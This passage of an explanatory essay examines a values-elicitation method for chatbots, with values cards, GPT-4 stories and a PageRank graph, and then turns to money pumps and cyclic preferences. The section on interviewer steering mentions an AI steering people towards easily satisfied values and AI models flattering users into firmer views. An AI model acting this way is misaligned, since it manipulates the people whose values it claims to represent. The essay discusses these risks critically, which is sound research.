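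In the next stage, GPT-4 wrote short stories about a person who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They then used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, to find the wisest values. PageRank gives an arrow more weight when it comes from a value that itself ranks highly.

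The process took participants a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct values connected by 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% had gained respect for the other participants. On the abortion question, a value from a woman who had considered an abortion rose to the top as more people took part, although the algorithm had no data on who had relevant experience.

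Klingefjord and colleagues also report that the graph contained only one small cycle. This is weak evidence of agreement, because 85 values form 3,570 pairs and 100 arrows can connect fewer than 3% of them, which leaves little opportunity for cycles. The researchers also left out conflicts they couldn't resolve, which happened about 4% of the time. And since each arrow records a majority view across different people, even a graph without cycles wouldn't show that any one participant had consistent values.

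PageRank may also not be the right algorithm. It passes support along a chain of arrows, so using it means assuming that if B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, people would also find C wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues found some evidence for this over a single step, but say that it needs more research. niplav considered PageRank for repairing preferences and rejected it because it doesn't always give the highest score to the best option in a perfectly consistent ranking.

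### What the participants' approval shows

The high approval matters if the aim is to set rules for a chatbot that people with different politics will use, because people are more likely to accept the results of a process they think is fair. Participants who began with ideological statements felt as well represented as everyone else.

The 89.1% is weaker evidence that the cards describe what participants already valued, because people in the choice blindness experiments also endorsed answers that were the opposite of their own. A values card is less suspect, since it comes from the person's own conversation and they can edit it. But GPT-4 writes well, and many people would readily recognise themselves in a sympathetic description. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a card based on someone else's interview and asking whether it expressed what they cared about. If they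 approved of it nearly as often, the 89.1% would be very little evidence that the cards capture people's own values.

Part of what a person values may also be lost in the interview. Edelman and colleagues describe people who first wanted the chatbot to tell the girl not to have an abortion because the Bible forbids it. After the interview, they said they paid attention to things such as opportunities for her to consult trusted mentors. That may have been their deeper value all along, but someone who believes that obeying scripture matters for its own sake could reasonably complain that the interviewer had replaced their value with one that is easier to agree with.

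The stories raise a similar concern. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that its biases could affect the results. A skilled writer can make many changes look wise. If readers also approved of an equally good story about the opposite change, their approval would be evidence of good storytelling rather than of a gain in wisdom.

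### Whether the interviewer steers the answer

Any procedure that questions people about their values could push them towards particular answers. Armstrong thinks the risk grows with the amount of contact, because a longer exchange can create more extreme preferences. The risk is also greater if the questioner has something to gain. For example, an AI whose goal is to satisfy the values it is asking about has a reason to steer people towards values that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong believes designers can remove this incentive.

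An interviewer with nothing to gain could still influence the answers. Edelman and colleagues point out that after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to tell which answers users would have given on their own and which were suggestions they simply accepted. AI models also tend to give answers that please their users, so someone who voices a half-formed view may get praise for it and become more sure of it.

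Klingefjord and colleagues expected values cards to resist some kinds of influence. They thought that people learn what to pay attention to by making choices, and that a rousing speech can't easily replace that experience. This is plausible for someone who has often advised friends in trouble, but less so for a participant who had never thought about what to say to a girl considering an abortion and then approved a card that GPT-4 had written.

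A person may change their answer because they have heard a good argument for the first time, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a distortion. Edelman and colleagues list the difference between moral help and subtle manipulation as an open research question. They also note that users may be satisfied with a system because it has understood their preferences or because it has quietly changed them.

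A person can take precautions without waiting for an answer. They can write down their views before the interview to see what changed, then talk to a second interviewer who argues for the opposite view, and compare the two results a week later. If they agree with whoever spoke last, they probably don't have a firm view yet.

### Whether to become coherent at all

Building one coherent set of values would be unnecessary if people could do just as well with inconsistent preferences. The main argument that they can't is the money pump, in which someone with inconsistent preferences pays for a series of swaps and ends up back where they began. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can protect themselves without changing any preference, by never accepting something they like less than an option they turned down earlier.

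Philosophers proposed this rule for people with gaps in their preferences, but it also protects the candidate whose preferences form a cycle. The candidate holds A and pays to swap it for C, which they prefer. The dean then offers B. The candidate prefers B to C, but under the rule they refuse, because they have already given up A, which they prefer to B. They have paid one fee for a contract they like better than their first. The rule also defeats the cleverer version of the scheme, in which the dean offers in turn to let the candidate keep A for a fee, swap A for B, or swap A for C. By the third offer the candidate would have turned down B, so they couldn't accept C, which they like less. Since they know they will end up with A anyway, they have no reason to pay to keep it.

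Oddly, the rule makes the candidate's decision about C depend on expired offers that can no longer affect what they get. Gustafsson thinks a rational person should look only at what is still possible, and his argument succeeds if that assumption is right. Others find it natural to remember what one has passed up. The rule protects the candidate's money, but it doesn't show which job they want, because their final contract also depends on where they started and the order of the offers.

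Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, asked in the title of a 2021 essay, *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less?* It is hard to say by what standard coherence would be an improvement. If the candidate drops their preference for C over A, they will turn down the better-paid post in future, which is a loss by the preference they have now. The other two repairs have the same defect. Becoming coherent would save the candidate the money they might lose to deans who charge for swaps, but such deans are rare, and a simple rule is enough to deal with them.

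The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou argues in *Choosing Well* (2023) that cyclic preferences can be reasonable. In a famous example from 1990, Warren Quinn described a person wearing a device that delivers a constant electric current, which is tiny at first. Each week they can receive $10,000 for permanently turning it up one notch. They can't feel the difference between one notch and the next, so each time they prefer to take the money. After a thousand notches they are rich but in agony, and would give back all the money to return to the beginning.

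None of the weekly preferences looks mistaken, so it is hard to say which one the person should give up. Andreou argues that they can keep them all, provided they don't follow them to a terrible result. People also judge outcomes in broad categories such as good, acceptable and terrible. If the person stops while their situation is still good, they have chosen well, even though one more notch would have looked slightly better.

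Smoking is similar, since no single cigarette makes a noticeable difference to anyone's health. A smoker who waits for an evening when abstaining looks better than smoking may wait for decades. They could instead decide to stop on the last day of March. They needn't believe that this is the best date, or that their preference on any evening was wrong, but they have to keep to the date even when the first of April looks just as good.
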